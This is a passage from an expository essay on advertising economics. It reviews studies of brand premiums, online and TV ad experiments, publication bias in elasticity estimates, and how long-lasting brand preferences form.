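In 2013, CVS, a large American pharmacy chain, charged $6.29 for a hundred Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for a hundred of its own, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied why anyone pays the difference. Pharmacists should be about as willing as other people to pay for Bayer if it offers something real, such as reliability or a comforting familiarity, but they should buy the cheaper tablets if shoppers choose Bayer because they know too little.

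The researchers used purchase records from 2004 to 2011 from American households that scan the barcodes of everything they buy, and surveyed the same households about their occupations and knowledge of the products. National brands made up 26% of the headache pills that the average household bought, but only 9% of those that pharmacists bought. Even among people with similar incomes and other demographics who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and quarter, pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points less likely than people outside health care to choose the national brand. Shoppers who could name the active ingredients of all five leading brands were 19 points less likely to choose the national brand than shoppers who could name none.

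Free samples and staff discounts probably don't explain most of the gap, because it was almost as large among shoppers who were not currently working. Thrift among pharmacists doesn't seem to explain it either, since they were no more likely than anyone else to buy cheap salt and sugar. Chefs were 12 points more likely to buy those. But chefs also bought more store-brand headache pills, by 11 points, so some of what separates experts from other shoppers may be more general than knowledge of one kind of product.

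The best evidence that knowledge explains the gap comes from shoppers who could name every ingredient and thought store brands just as safe. Among them, pharmacists and physicians differed from everyone else by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. But nobody randomized what people knew. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which telling consumers that the active ingredients were similar had no discernible effect on what they chose. Pharmacists know more than the ingredients, including which facts matter, and that knowledge may be harder to pass on.

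None of the three accounts fits these results neatly. The shopper and the pharmacist both want to get rid of a headache, so there is no reason to think their tastes differ. The shopper seems to have a mistaken belief. It is less certain that advertising gave her that belief, because the study compared buyers, not advertisements. The researchers found suggestive evidence, though, that knowledge makes more difference in health categories with heavier advertising.

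A shopper who has bought Bayer for twenty years might switch brands if she knew what a pharmacist knows. If so, she never had a lasting preference for Bayer by the definition used here, even though her purchases look the same as those of someone who did. Much of the apparent brand loyalty in this market probably comes from lacking that knowledge.

### An advertisement that changes the drug

Bronnenberg and colleagues admit that their reasoning fails if believing in a brand makes its pills work better. The pharmacist would then miss a real benefit, and a friend who explained active ingredients to the shopper would harm her. This is an unusually literal form of the complementary view, and researchers can test it by measuring how a drug affects people's bodies after they have seen it advertised.

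Emir Kamenica, Robert Naclerio and Anup Malani did so in 2013 with an allergy drug. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 340 people watched a film with advertisements for either Claritin or its competitor Zyrtec. Half had tested positive for a common allergy, and all received a Claritin tablet at the start, knowing what it was. The researchers then measured how strongly each person's skin reacted to histamine, the substance behind allergic itching and swelling, and compared the result with a test done before the tablet. A skin reaction is a better measure than asking people how they feel because they can't easily adjust it to please the experimenter.

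According to UChicago Medicine's *Advertising that makes your allergy meds work better*, the advertisements didn't affect the skin of people who had experienced allergies, or their opinion of Claritin. Among people without allergies, Claritin worked much better in those who had seen Claritin advertisements than in those who had seen Zyrtec advertisements, and they also had more confidence in it. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, reports that the researchers limited their conclusion to people whose beliefs about the drug are "sufficiently malleable". That might include new allergy sufferers, who make up at most 15% of patients taking these drugs.

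The result supports the complementary view, but only for people with no experience of the product, and most of them had no reason to take it. It also gives some support to the informative view, since the advertisement seems to have affected the body by changing a belief. But the Zyrtec advertisements claimed that Zyrtec works two hours faster than Claritin. They may have made Claritin less effective by making people doubt it, in which case Claritin's own advertisements might not have made it more effective at all. A third group that saw no drug advertisements would have helped to settle this.

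Evidence on painkillers is mixed. *Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments*, a systematic review, describes one experiment in which relabelling branded ibuprofen as generic had no significant effect on the side effects people reported. In another, people who watched a video correcting their beliefs about generic medicines reported fewer than half as many side effects as a control group, and this held for both branded and generic pills. Beliefs about medicines therefore affect the side effects people report, but a brand name may do little to change those beliefs.

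In the allergy study, the advertisement changed what the drug did for some people, but presumably not how much they wanted relief from itching. Since nobody had to buy anything, the study also doesn't directly show that the advertisement changed anyone's choices.

### Paying to be noticed

Nelson argued that people can learn something from the mere fact that a seller pays to advertise. This is difficult to test because an advertisement normally also tells people that the product exists and puts it in front of them, often with an attractive picture. To isolate what people learn from the payment, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same advertisement and tell only some of them that it is an advertisement.

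Researchers working with a mobile restaurant-search platform randomly assigned about 200,000 users in 13 Asian cities to see or not see advertisements for more than 600 local restaurants. Among users who saw the advertisements, they also randomized whether the platform disclosed that a listing was a paid advertisement. Disclosure raised calls to the restaurant by 77%, though the advertisements were otherwise identical.

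This appears to support Nelson strongly. Diners may have taken the payment as a sign of a good restaurant. The main alternative is that the label drew attention to the listing. Neither explanation involves a change of taste. People called a different restaurant because they noticed it or thought better of it, and after one dinner they would have their own opinion. The advertisements also worked better when people knew what they were, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that advertising works mainly by bypassing people's judgment.

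### Counting the facts in advertisements

Researchers can also study the advertisements themselves, rather than buyers, and count the facts in them. *Information Content of Advertising* (Anderson, Ciliberto and Liaukonyte, 2012) did this for over-the-counter painkillers in the United States. An earlier version of the paper describes the data as video files of all the industry's advertisements from 2001 to 2005. The researchers counted each objective claim about the product as one "information cue" and defined everything else in the advertisement as persuasion.

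They reason that a commercial has a fixed number of seconds and each fact uses up some of them. A firm starts with its most useful fact and keeps adding facts as long as the next one would sell more pills than the same seconds of, say, a grandmother playing with her grandchildren. A firm whose drug is stronger or safer has better facts to offer, so it should include more of them. But a firm that competes with popular generic versions of its drug has a reason to include fewer, because telling people that ibuprofen works quickly also helps to sell the shop's own ibuprofen, which is the same drug.

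The advertisements fitted both predictions. Those for higher-quality brands included more facts, and those for brands facing strong generic competitors included fewer. Advertisements for larger brands also included fewer, perhaps because people already knew about the brands. Advertisements that compared the product with a competitor's included more. This fits the evidence on pharmacists. The makers of branded painkillers seem to say least about their products when an informed shopper would have the best reason to buy something cheaper.

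Other studies have found few facts in medicine advertisements. *Legal and scientific deficiencies of drug advertisements on German television* examined 52 television clips, of which 30 did not explain the drug's effect. In the 16 that explained it aloud, the explanation averaged four seconds. *Drug advertisements in daily newspapers* examined 181 advertisements in a Hanover newspaper, where there is more room for detail. Only 46 mentioned any studies, and in 13 of those the studies were unrelated to the advertised drug.

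The restaurant experiment shows that people can draw conclusions from an advertisement that go beyond what it states, so we can't conclude that most of this advertising works by persuasion. Someone with a sore throat can learn that a remedy exists from a clip that explains nothing. Counting facts is a good way to study what firms choose to say, but it can't show whether viewers changed their beliefs, choices or tastes.

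### Why the answer depends on the product

Bronnenberg and colleagues extended their comparison from headache pills to 50 categories of health products and 241 of food and drink. Their experts were pharmacists and physicians for health products, and chefs for food and drink. The researchers estimated what share of each group national brands would have if every shopper chose as these experts do and prices stayed the same.

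| Products | National brands' share now | Share if everyone chose like an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Headache remedies | 26% | 12% |
| Other health products | 44% | 37% |
| Salt, sugar and baking soda | 40% | 31% |
| Other food and drink | 58% | 57% |

So missing knowledge accounts for about half of purchases of branded headache pills, but almost none of purchases of branded food and drink, apart from simple staples. The researchers estimate that the average household would gain only $7.92 a year from shopping for all these products with an expert's knowledge.

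Prescription drugs are a different case because many patients don't know that a treatment exists. Sinkinson and Starc (2017), in *Ask Your Doctor?*, studied American television advertising for these drugs, using the disruption that election campaigns cause in local advertising markets, which is unrelated to demand for medicine. A drug's advertisements took sales from other advertised brands but raised sales of unadvertised drugs in the same class, mainly by bringing in new customers. The unadvertised drugs would not have gained if the advertisements had only made people fonder of one brand, so some viewers must have learned that their condition was treatable or been reminded to see a doctor about it.

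The best place to look for changed tastes is therefore among familiar foods and drinks, where people have had plenty of chances to learn about the products and even chefs keep paying extra for the national brand. But chefs may pay more because the branded product has a better recipe, because the brand adds to their enjoyment, or because they have eaten it since childhood and come to like it best. Only in the last case would their preferences have changed, and comparing experts with other shoppers at one point in time can't show whether that happened or whether advertising contributed.

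## How much advertising changes sales

An advertisement can sell coffee by informing people, changing their tastes or making the coffee more enjoyable. Whichever it does, researchers measure its effect on sales in two ways, lift and elasticity.

*Lift* is the percentage by which an outcome is higher among people shown the advertisements than among a randomly chosen group not shown them. Suppose the makers of brand B coffee show an online advertisement to a million people chosen at random and withhold it from another million. If 1,080 people in the first group buy the coffee and 1,000 in the second group do, the lift is 8%, or 80 extra buyers per million people shown the advertisement.

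The other measure is the advertising elasticity from Dorfman and Steiner's rule, the percentage change in sales per one percent change in advertising. If this elasticity, ε, stays the same as advertising grows, multiplying advertising by k multiplies sales by k^ε. With an elasticity of 0.03, doubling a brand's advertising raises its sales by about 2% (2^0.03 ≈ 1.021).

Lift compares a campaign with no campaign at all, whereas elasticity compares it with a slightly larger or smaller one, so the 8% lift doesn't mean that B's campaign worked four times as well. Suppose every dollar of B's campaign sold the same amount of coffee. Then 1% more advertising would add 0.8 purchases to the 1,080, an elasticity of about 0.074. If instead the first few advertisements won over nearly everyone who would ever respond, another 1% would add almost nothing, and the elasticity would be close to zero. The lift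 is 8% in both cases. A brand with a tiny elasticity might therefore still lose a lot of business if it stopped advertising altogether.

### Experiments on Google and Facebook

Online platforms measure lift by changing the results of their own ad auctions. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) describes how Facebook does this. Facebook randomly assigns each user in the target audience to a test group or a control group. Advertisers then bid for each available ad space. If brand B wins the space for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up's advertisement instead, which is what that person would have seen if B had not been advertising.

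Many people in the test group never see the advertisement either, because they don't log in or don't scroll far enough. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which 0.8% of the control group and 1.2% of the test group buy the product. If only half of the test group saw the advertisement, that half must account for the whole gap of 0.4 percentage points, so the advertisement raised their rate of buying by 0.8 points. To get the lift, researchers divide those 0.8 points by the rate at which the people who saw the advertisement would have bought anyway. That rate may well be above the control group's 0.8%, since people who spend a lot of time on Facebook tend to do more online.

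*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) collected 432 experiments on Google's display network, which places advertisements on about two million websites. The experiments lasted 20 days on average and reached about 4 million users each. The median increase was 17% for visits to the advertiser's website and 8% for *conversions*, the actions the advertiser wants users to take, often purchases.

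The middle 90% of the lifts in conversions ranged from −9% to 83%. Only 53 of the 184 experiments that recorded conversions found a clear increase, but chance would have produced about five if none of the advertisements had worked. So display advertising clearly sells things, even though most of these advertisers could not have proved it from their own experiment.

These advertisers had medium or large budgets and had chosen to experiment, so they may be better at advertising than most firms. But the experiments probably missed some sales. Google identified people by browser, so it could miss a sale when someone saw an advertisement on a phone and bought the product on a laptop. The lifts also exclude the period after the campaign, which brought a modest further gain in visits on average.

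Facebook's results are similar. *Close Enough* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) studied 663 large American experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. The median lift was 29% for early steps such as viewing a page, 18% for middle steps such as putting something in a shopping cart, and 5% for final steps, mostly purchases. In a typical campaign, about 2 in every 10,000 people who saw the advertisements took the final step because of them. Johnson and colleagues found a similar decline, with a 10% lift in visits typically accompanied by a lift of only about 5% in conversions. The people an advertisement draws in are less likely to buy than a site's usual visitors, perhaps because many of them are merely curious.

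Across all the outcomes on Facebook, the median lift was 9%, but a few campaigns with very large lifts raised the average to 52%. Some of those lifts are large only in percentage terms. If 2 people in 10,000 would have bought a product anyway, 2 more buyers are enough for a lift of 100%.

Gordon and colleagues also checked how well an analyst could estimate advertising's effect without the control group. They gave machine-learning models more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would buy. For final steps, where the experiments had found a median lift of 5%, their two methods gave estimates of 24% and 64%. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023), the same three researchers tested a cruder and more common measure, which credits an advertisement with any conversion within seven days of a click on it. Much of what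 advertisers believe about their own success comes from counts of this kind. In 998 Facebook experiments, the measure overstated the true effect by a third on average.

### What a dollar buys on Meta

Most of these experiments involved firms that had asked for them, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can experiment on nearly all its advertisers. For a week in April 2022, it withheld the advertisements of more than 200,000 American firms from a small random share of their audiences. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) reports that each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue. Advertising raised the number of purchases by 25% according to the paper's introduction and 29% according to its results section.

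Both figures are far above the median of 5% in *Close Enough*. One reason is that a few very successful campaigns can raise an average without affecting a median. Another is that *Close Enough* included only outcomes with at least 5,000 conversions in the test group, which excludes most small businesses. A small online shop may have few customers who didn't come through an advertisement, so the same number of extra sales is a much larger percentage increase for it than for a large firm.

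A firm that earns $3.31 in sales from a dollar of advertising breaks even that week only if it keeps at least 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. But the experiment counted only online purchases, so it missed any purchases the advertising prompted in physical shops. Tadelis and colleagues mention an earlier study of a large retailer in which 93% of the extra purchases took place in shops.

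The newest figure is $4.13 per dollar, from a study of more than a million campaigns that Meta ran in April 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, Meta used the same randomized method as in 2022 and credited AI improvements to its advertising system for the 25% rise since then. Meta's *Over Half a Trillion Dollars, 3.4 Million U.S. Jobs* (2025) gives a higher return, $4.52, for firms using its new AI-driven advertising tools. If firms chose whether to use those tools, part of the higher return may be due to differences between the firms. Tadelis and colleagues found that more experienced advertisers earned considerably higher returns.

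Meta sells the advertising that these studies evaluate. It published the 2025 and 2026 figures itself, and four of the 2023 paper's seven authors worked there and owned its stock. The outside authors were also paid for part of their work. Randomization makes it hard to invent an effect, but Meta chose the week, the kinds of campaign and the average it announced.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, offer a more useful number for judging how hard it is to change a choice. They ran experiments on the campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram and worked out what each firm paid for one *extra* customer, someone who would not otherwise have bought from it in that period. The median was $38.16. A tenth of advertisers paid less than $5.86, and another tenth paid more than $241.95. (Two of the four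 authors worked at Meta at the time. Meta could check the paper for confidential data but could not block it because of its results.)

If the makers of brand B earn $4 on a packet of coffee and spend the median amount on advertising to gain a customer, that customer has to buy about ten packets before the advertising pays for itself. Getting someone to choose brand B once is therefore worth far less to the makers than getting them to prefer it or buy it out of habit.

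The cost of gaining an extra customer also depends on the platform's data. Meta normally uses records from advertisers' websites of who has bought what to find likely buyers. When Wernerfelt and colleagues had it look for people likely to click instead, the median cost of an extra customer rose by 31%, to $49.93. The messages were the same in both cases. Some of the success of online advertising therefore comes from finding people who are ready to buy, without being any more persuasive to each of them.

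### When eBay stopped paying for searches

The same issue is greater in search advertising, because someone who types "ebay shoes" probably means to buy from eBay anyway. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, describes what happened when eBay turned off its paid links at the top of search results.

eBay stopped paying for searches that included its own name on MSN, Microsoft's search service, but continued to pay on Google. According to the *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”* (2015), clicks from MSN to eBay were 5.6% lower afterwards. Some of that drop could have been seasonal, so the researchers used clicks from Google over the same period as a comparison. They concluded that the advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit. People who wanted eBay could click on the ordinary free link just below.

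Advertisements on searches that didn't mention eBay brought in some purchases from people who were new to eBay or used it rarely. Frequent users would have bought as much without the advertisements, but their clicks made up most of what eBay paid, so the advertisements lost money on average.

The contrast between new and frequent users resembles what Ackerberg found with yogurt, and the natural explanation is again that frequent users had little left to learn. Search advertising may still be useful to most firms, because very few are as well known as eBay was, and a shop that nobody has heard of can't count on people typing its name.

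### Television

A television station broadcasts the same commercials to everyone in its area, which makes it hard to randomize who sees them. In the 1980s, however, a research firm could send different commercials by cable to different households in its test markets and record what each household bought. Lodish and colleagues (1995) analysed 389 of these *split-cable* tests in *How TV-Advertising Works*. Some tests varied the amount of advertising, and others varied its content.

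The average elasticity for established products in the tests was 0.05, according to *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021), so a brand that doubled its advertising could expect to sell about 3.5% more. Shapiro and colleagues consider the tests a good benchmark because they were randomized and Lodish and colleagues almost certainly didn't select them for their results. But each test can have included at most about 3,000 households, so the average is much more reliable than the result for any one brand.

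Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works* summarises Lodish's findings more favourably, reporting that sales rose by 18% on average when television advertisements worked. That average leaves out all the campaigns that failed, and an advertiser planning a campaign doesn't know whether it will work. The tests also covered so few households that they could detect an effect only if it was large or if luck had inflated it.

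Split-cable tests completed up to 2003 suggested that extra advertising for established products had become somewhat more effective since the mid-1990s, according to Hu, Hayati and colleagues' *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*. That finding came from Hu, Lodish and Krieger's *An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests*, which only partly updated the 1995 work because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat its detailed survey of each campaign.

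Shapiro and colleagues studied 288 brands of packaged consumer goods, using sales in individual shops and the number of commercials in each local television market. They relied on accidents in how firms buy commercials rather than on an experiment. Firms book as much as 80% of television advertising well in advance, often in bulk, and what remains is cheap in some cities and expensive or sold out in others. Suppose a coffee company wants more commercials in March and can find cheap ones in Denver but not in Dallas. People in Denver then see more of its commercials for reasons unrelated to how much coffee they want. The researchers checked whether each shop's sales differed from what was normal for that shop, the time of year and the national trend when local advertising happened to be higher.

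The median brand's advertising elasticity was 0.014, which means that doubling its advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. The average elasticity was 0.023. Both figures include immediate and later sales. Two thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The method fails if firms can foresee a temporary jump in local demand and buy commercials to match. But this would usually make advertising look more effective than it is, so it is unlikely to explain such small estimates. Firms that advertised to offset falling sales would make advertising look less effective than it is, but they would have to time their commercials city by city, which is difficult given how firms buy television time.

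Shapiro and colleagues calculate that more than 80% of the brands would have made more money by advertising a little less in a typical week. Only a third appeared to earn back what they spent on advertising over the whole year, though the estimates are too uncertain to be confident about any particular brand. The researchers suggest that some managers fear for their careers if they show that their advertising loses money, and that others overestimate how well it works. They heard support for both explanations when they talked to managers.

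### How published estimates came to be too high

Managers could have got an exaggerated idea of advertising's effect from the research itself. Shapiro and colleagues cite three earlier reviews of published studies, the latest from 2011, which put the average long-run elasticity above 0.15. That is about ten times the median in Shapiro and colleagues' own study.

*Publication bias* is probably a large part of the difference. Researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, so studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.03, and many teams try to measure it with a standard error of 0.05. An estimate is significant only if it is about twice its standard error, which here means at least 0.098. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate from these teams that shows advertising raising sales will be more than three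 times the true value, even if every team did its work honestly. In an earlier draft of their paper, Shapiro and co-authors argued that advertising research is especially prone to this problem because the true effects are small.

Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, tried to undo the damage. They gathered 538 published elasticities, which came from statistical models of past sales and advertising. Without publication bias, precise and imprecise studies should find similar effects on average. If only significant results get published, the imprecise studies will report larger effects, because they need larger effects to be significant. The researchers therefore fitted a line of the form

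reported elasticity = b₀ + b₁ × standard error.

The slope b₁ measures how strongly the reported effect rises with imprecision. The intercept b₀ is the elasticity that one would expect from a perfectly precise study, which has no need of luck to be significant. (When they find a real effect, they use the square of the standard error instead, which gives a better estimate of its size.)

This correction lowers the average long-run elasticity to 0.03 and the average short-run elasticity to 0.0008. At that short-run elasticity, doubling a brand's advertising would raise its immediate sales by less than 0.1%.

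A slope can have other causes. For instance, if small studies tend to examine new products, they might report larger effects because advertising does more for new products. Korkames and colleagues guard against this by adjusting for differences between the studies and trying other correction methods. The strongest reason to believe their result is that it is close to the results from the randomized television tests and the 288 brands, which nobody selected for being significant.

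| Estimate | Elasticity | Rise in sales if advertising doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues, median brand | 0.014 | 1.0% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, average | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| Korkames and colleagues, long-run average after correction | 0.03 | 2.1% |
| Lodish and colleagues, established products | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| Earlier reviews of published studies | 0.15 | 11.0% |

Small differences in this table mean large differences in how much a firm should spend on advertising. By Dorfman and Steiner's rule, a firm with a price elasticity of 2 should spend 7.5% of its revenue on advertising if its advertising elasticity is 0.15, but only 0.7% if it is 0.014.

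The average elasticity is 0.03, but Korkames and colleagues put the usual range at 0.003 to 0.10, with values near the top only under highly favourable conditions. They find the highest elasticities for internet advertising. They also think that advertising has become more effective over the years, and that the estimates have fallen anyway because the methods for combining studies have improved faster. The television evidence comes mostly from groceries and household goods that many buyers have known for decades, so it is a poor guide to what advertising can do for something people have never heard of.

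### Profitable and still invisible

Firms often can't measure the returns on their own advertising precisely enough to settle how much it changes sales. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 online experiments, most of which reached millions of customers, with large American retailers and brokerages. They calculated each campaign's return on investment, which is the profit from extra sales minus the cost of the advertising, as a percentage of that cost. The median confidence interval for this return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

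A campaign with no effect has a return of −100%, since the firm loses everything it spent, and a campaign that breaks even has a return of 0%. These returns are 100 points apart, so a typical experiment in this collection could leave a firm unsure whether its advertising had done nothing or had broken even.

The retailer described earlier, whose customers spend $7 each on average with a standard deviation of $75, makes the reason clear. Its campaign costs 14 cents per person, and half of any extra sales is profit. With a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference in sales is

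75 × √(2 / 1,000,000) ≈ $0.106.

The standard error is about 5.3 cents of profit, or 38% of what the campaign cost, so a 95% confidence interval extends 74 percentage points either side of the estimated return. If the estimate is 25%, the true return could plausibly be anything from −49% to 99%.

The retailer needs a lift of 4% to break even, so a lift of 3% instead of 5% turns its 25% return into a 25% loss. To tell a return of 15% from one of −5%, it would need an interval of about 10 percentage points either way. That takes around 55 million people in each group, or 110 million altogether, about a third of the US population. Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, likewise estimates that such questions require hundreds of millions of person-weeks or more. With so little feedback, a firm can waste money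 on advertising for years without finding out. Lewis and Rao point out that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising.

An experiment's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. About three quarters of the Facebook experiments in *Close Enough* had at least an even chance of detecting a lift of 10%. But the median lift for final steps was only 5%, so many of those experiments were likely to miss a typical effect. Therefore, although about 40% of the experiments found no significant change in final steps, we can't infer that 40% of the campaigns failed.

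A null result does rule out large effects, however. If the retailer tests its campaign on 100,000 people in each group and finds no difference, the true lift could still be as high as 9%, more than twice what it needs to break even, but it is very unlikely to be 20%. Across these studies, researchers could easily have detected advertising that greatly increased the sales of a large, established firm, and they rarely found any. Small effects are much harder to distinguish from no effect.

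Effects are small partly because advertisements are cheap. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertisement costs half a cent to show to one person and each sale earns $30 of profit, so it breaks even if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. If it did much better than that, the firm and its rivals would buy more advertising until the extra sales were no longer worth the price. In the campaigns they studied, a firm typically spent between 15 and 40 cents per person over about two weeks, and even an intense campaign got only about 2% of the attention that a person gave to advertising. These experiments therefore measure the effect of a small amount of advertising, and they are weak evidence about what would happen if a single persuader had much more of someone's time.

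## How long the effects last and how brand tastes form

If an advertisement has changed what the coffee shopper likes, she should keep buying brand B after the advertisement stops. If it only reminded her of B, she will probably go back to A within days or weeks. So the first test of whether a preference has changed is how long the effect lasts. If the effect disappears within a fortnight, the preference probably didn't change. But a lasting effect doesn't prove that it did, because a new habit or belief can also last for years.

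### The weeks after a campaign

*Carryover* is the part of an advertisement's effect that appears after the advertisement has stopped. In the standard model, a fixed fraction δ of the effect survives each period, so an effect of size E has shrunk to δʲE after j periods. Suppose that on the day after B's campaign ends, it still brings 100 extra visits to B's website. If δ is 0.77 a day, it brings 77 the next day, 59 the day after that, and 16 a week after the first day. Added up, the visits come to

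100 / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 435,

and nine tenths of them arrive in the first nine days.

The figure of 0.77 comes from the 432 Google experiments by Johnson and colleagues. They could study carryover in only 89 of these, because they needed four weeks of data after the campaign, a large enough sample and some sign that the advertising had worked. In 58% of the 89, the extra visits kept accumulating after the campaign. The model that economists usually assume described the decline better than a straight line in only about half of those cases, or little more than a quarter of the 89, and 0.77 is the median for that group.

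Four weeks after the campaigns ended, the average gain in visits was 16% larger than on the last day, but the median was only 3% larger. The number of different people who had visited grew by a further 6% on average, and median growth was zero, so much of the later gain probably came from the same people returning.

In 32% of campaigns the carryover was negative, which means that the group shown the advertisements lost some of its lead after the campaign ended. The advertising had probably brought visits forward. For example, a shopper who was going to look at B's website at the end of the month sees an advertisement and looks on the tenth instead. She counts as an extra visit during the campaign, but by the end of the month her counterpart in the control group has visited too. A tenth of campaigns lost almost half of their gain or more. An advertiser who counted visits only during the campaign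 would have missed these losses.

These figures are rough. Google lost track of anyone who deleted their cookies, and some advertisers may have started new campaigns in the meantime.

### Television two years later

*A Summary of Fifty-Five In-Market Experimental Estimates of the Long-Term Effect* (1995), by Lodish and colleagues, reports on households followed for three years. In the first year, one group saw more commercials for an established product than a matched group did. For the next two years, both groups saw the same amount, and the researchers kept recording what they bought.

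When the extra commercials clearly raised sales in the first year, further gains over the next two years roughly doubled the total, mostly because households in the test group bought at a higher rate. Commercials that made no clear difference in the first year made none later either, which counts against the idea that advertising with no immediate effect on sales builds a preference that raises them later.

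"Clearly" is too strong, though, because according to Johnson and colleagues, a test qualified if its result would arise by chance less than one time in five. If luck had put slightly keener buyers in the group with more commercials, they would have bought more in all three years, and the researchers would have mistaken the difference for carryover. Matching the groups beforehand reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

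Taken at face value, the doubling implies that the effect of advertising fades slowly. In the standard model, when a year of extra advertising is followed by two years without it, the total gain is double the first-year gain only if about 97% of the effect survives each week. If 90% survived, the later two years would add only about a fifth to the first-year gain.

In their study of 288 brands, Shapiro and colleagues assumed that 90% of advertising's effect survives from one week to the next. The *Supplement to “TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability”* (2021) reports estimates for other values of this share, δ. The median elasticity was 0.002 if nothing survived to the next week, 0.014 at 90%, almost the same at 95%, and 0.007 if the effect never faded, so the typical brand's estimated effect was small under every assumption they tried. It is also hard to estimate δ from sales data,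 because if a brand's advertising has no effect, every value of δ fits equally well.

### People who moved to another state

Some brand tastes last far longer than these effects. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) reports that a leading American brand's market share differs by an average of 41 percentage points between its strongest and weakest areas. For example, a brand with 50% of sales in one city might have 9% in another. In six kinds of product, including ground coffee, the order in which the surviving brands first reached a city, often a century ago, predicts how they rank there today.

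This could be because people in different places have come to like different brands, or because their shops stock and promote different brands. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The evolution of brand preferences*, separated these explanations by studying people who had moved between states. When someone moves, the shelves, prices and local advertising around her change at once, but her past experience with brands does not. The researchers matched the purchases of nearly 40,000 households, in 238 kinds of product, with survey answers about where the main shopper was born and when she had moved.

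When shoppers moved to a new state, about 60% of the gap between the old state's brand shares and the new state's closed almost immediately in their purchases. The remaining 40% took more than 20 years to halve. Suppose brand B has 60% of coffee sales in the state where a shopper grew up and 20% in the state where she now lives. When she arrives, B's share of her purchases falls from 60% to about 36%. Twenty years later it is still above 28%.

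The 60% vanished as soon as prices and supply changed, so it was not a preference in the sense used here. The 40% is among the best evidence that lasting brand preferences exist. It persists even when people move and have to shop in unfamiliar stores, which is a version of the test for habit. Still, the packet looks the same in every state, and recognising it may be enough to keep a habit going.

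Movers might have resembled their new neighbours before they moved, or brand shares might have been different when they were young. The researchers checked the first possibility by observing households before and after a move, and the second with newspaper surveys of shoppers from 1948 to 1968. Their explanation also fits how purchases vary with the age at which people moved. People who moved as children buy much as the locals do, while those who moved later buy more like the people they left behind.

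But the study can't show what created the preference. Someone who grows up where B is popular sees its advertisements, drinks it with their family and buys it for years as an adult. Migrants had been exposed to all of these influences before they moved. Even people who moved before the age of five show a small gap. They had hardly had time to shop or watch many commercials, so they most likely got the preference from their parents. These preferences often had little to do with flavour, since shoppers routinely fail to tell leading brands apart in blind tests.

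Childhood preferences often change, too. Bronnenberg and Dubé describe a survey of 813 American schoolchildren in 1941, about a fifth of whom answered again as adults. Their favourite brands matched their earlier answers 39% of the time after 12 years and 26% after 20. Some of those matches must be coincidence, because many people name the most popular brand.

### Why younger Americans drink craft beer

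In 2018, craft beer made up 34% of the beer that American Millennials (born from 1981 onwards) bought to drink at home, compared with 20% for Baby Boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). The trade press attributed such differences to values, saying that younger people wanted small, local and authentic brands. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Joo (2021), in *Millennials and the Take-Off of Craft Brands*, tested a different explanation, that craft beer was in the shops when Millennials started drinking but not when their parents did.

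They used 15 years of purchases by more than 83,000 households, together with a history of where and when craft breweries opened. In their model, a drinker's purchases depend on current conditions and on past experience:

craft share now = α × (current conditions) + (1 − α) × (past experience).

Past experience is an average of the craft share in each earlier year of adult life, and δ sets how much distant years count relative to recent ones. The estimate of α was about 0.5, so the past matters about as much as the present. The estimate of δ was about 1 a year, which means that a beer drunk at 22 counts as much at 60 as one drunk at 59. Young drinkers therefore change easily and old ones hardly at all, because the previous year makes up half of a person's experience as a legal drinker at 23 but only a fortieth at 61.

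The researchers then calculated what Millennials would buy if they had been born in 1946 but kept their own generation's tastes, incomes and education. This removed 10.6 of the 12.4 percentage points that separated them from comparable Baby Boomers, or 85% of the gap. The uncertainty is wide, from 56% to 107%, and the top of that range would mean that Millennials are by nature slightly less fond of craft beer than Baby Boomers. Brewers may also choose to open where people already want craft beer. To address this, the researchers used differences in local population and, as a check, how long ago each state had legalised brewpubs. This works only if neither is otherwise related to local changes in taste.

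Bronnenberg and colleagues say that their result leaves little room for a difference in preferences between generations, by which they mean preferences that don't come from experience. Under the definition used here, someone who has come to rank craft beer above lager has acquired a preference, whatever caused it. The result does undermine the idea that a marked change in what a generation buys came from a change in its values, since most of it came from which products were available in shops. In an interview with Chicago Booth, Dubé attributed these habits to firms' "strategic decisions to supply variety".

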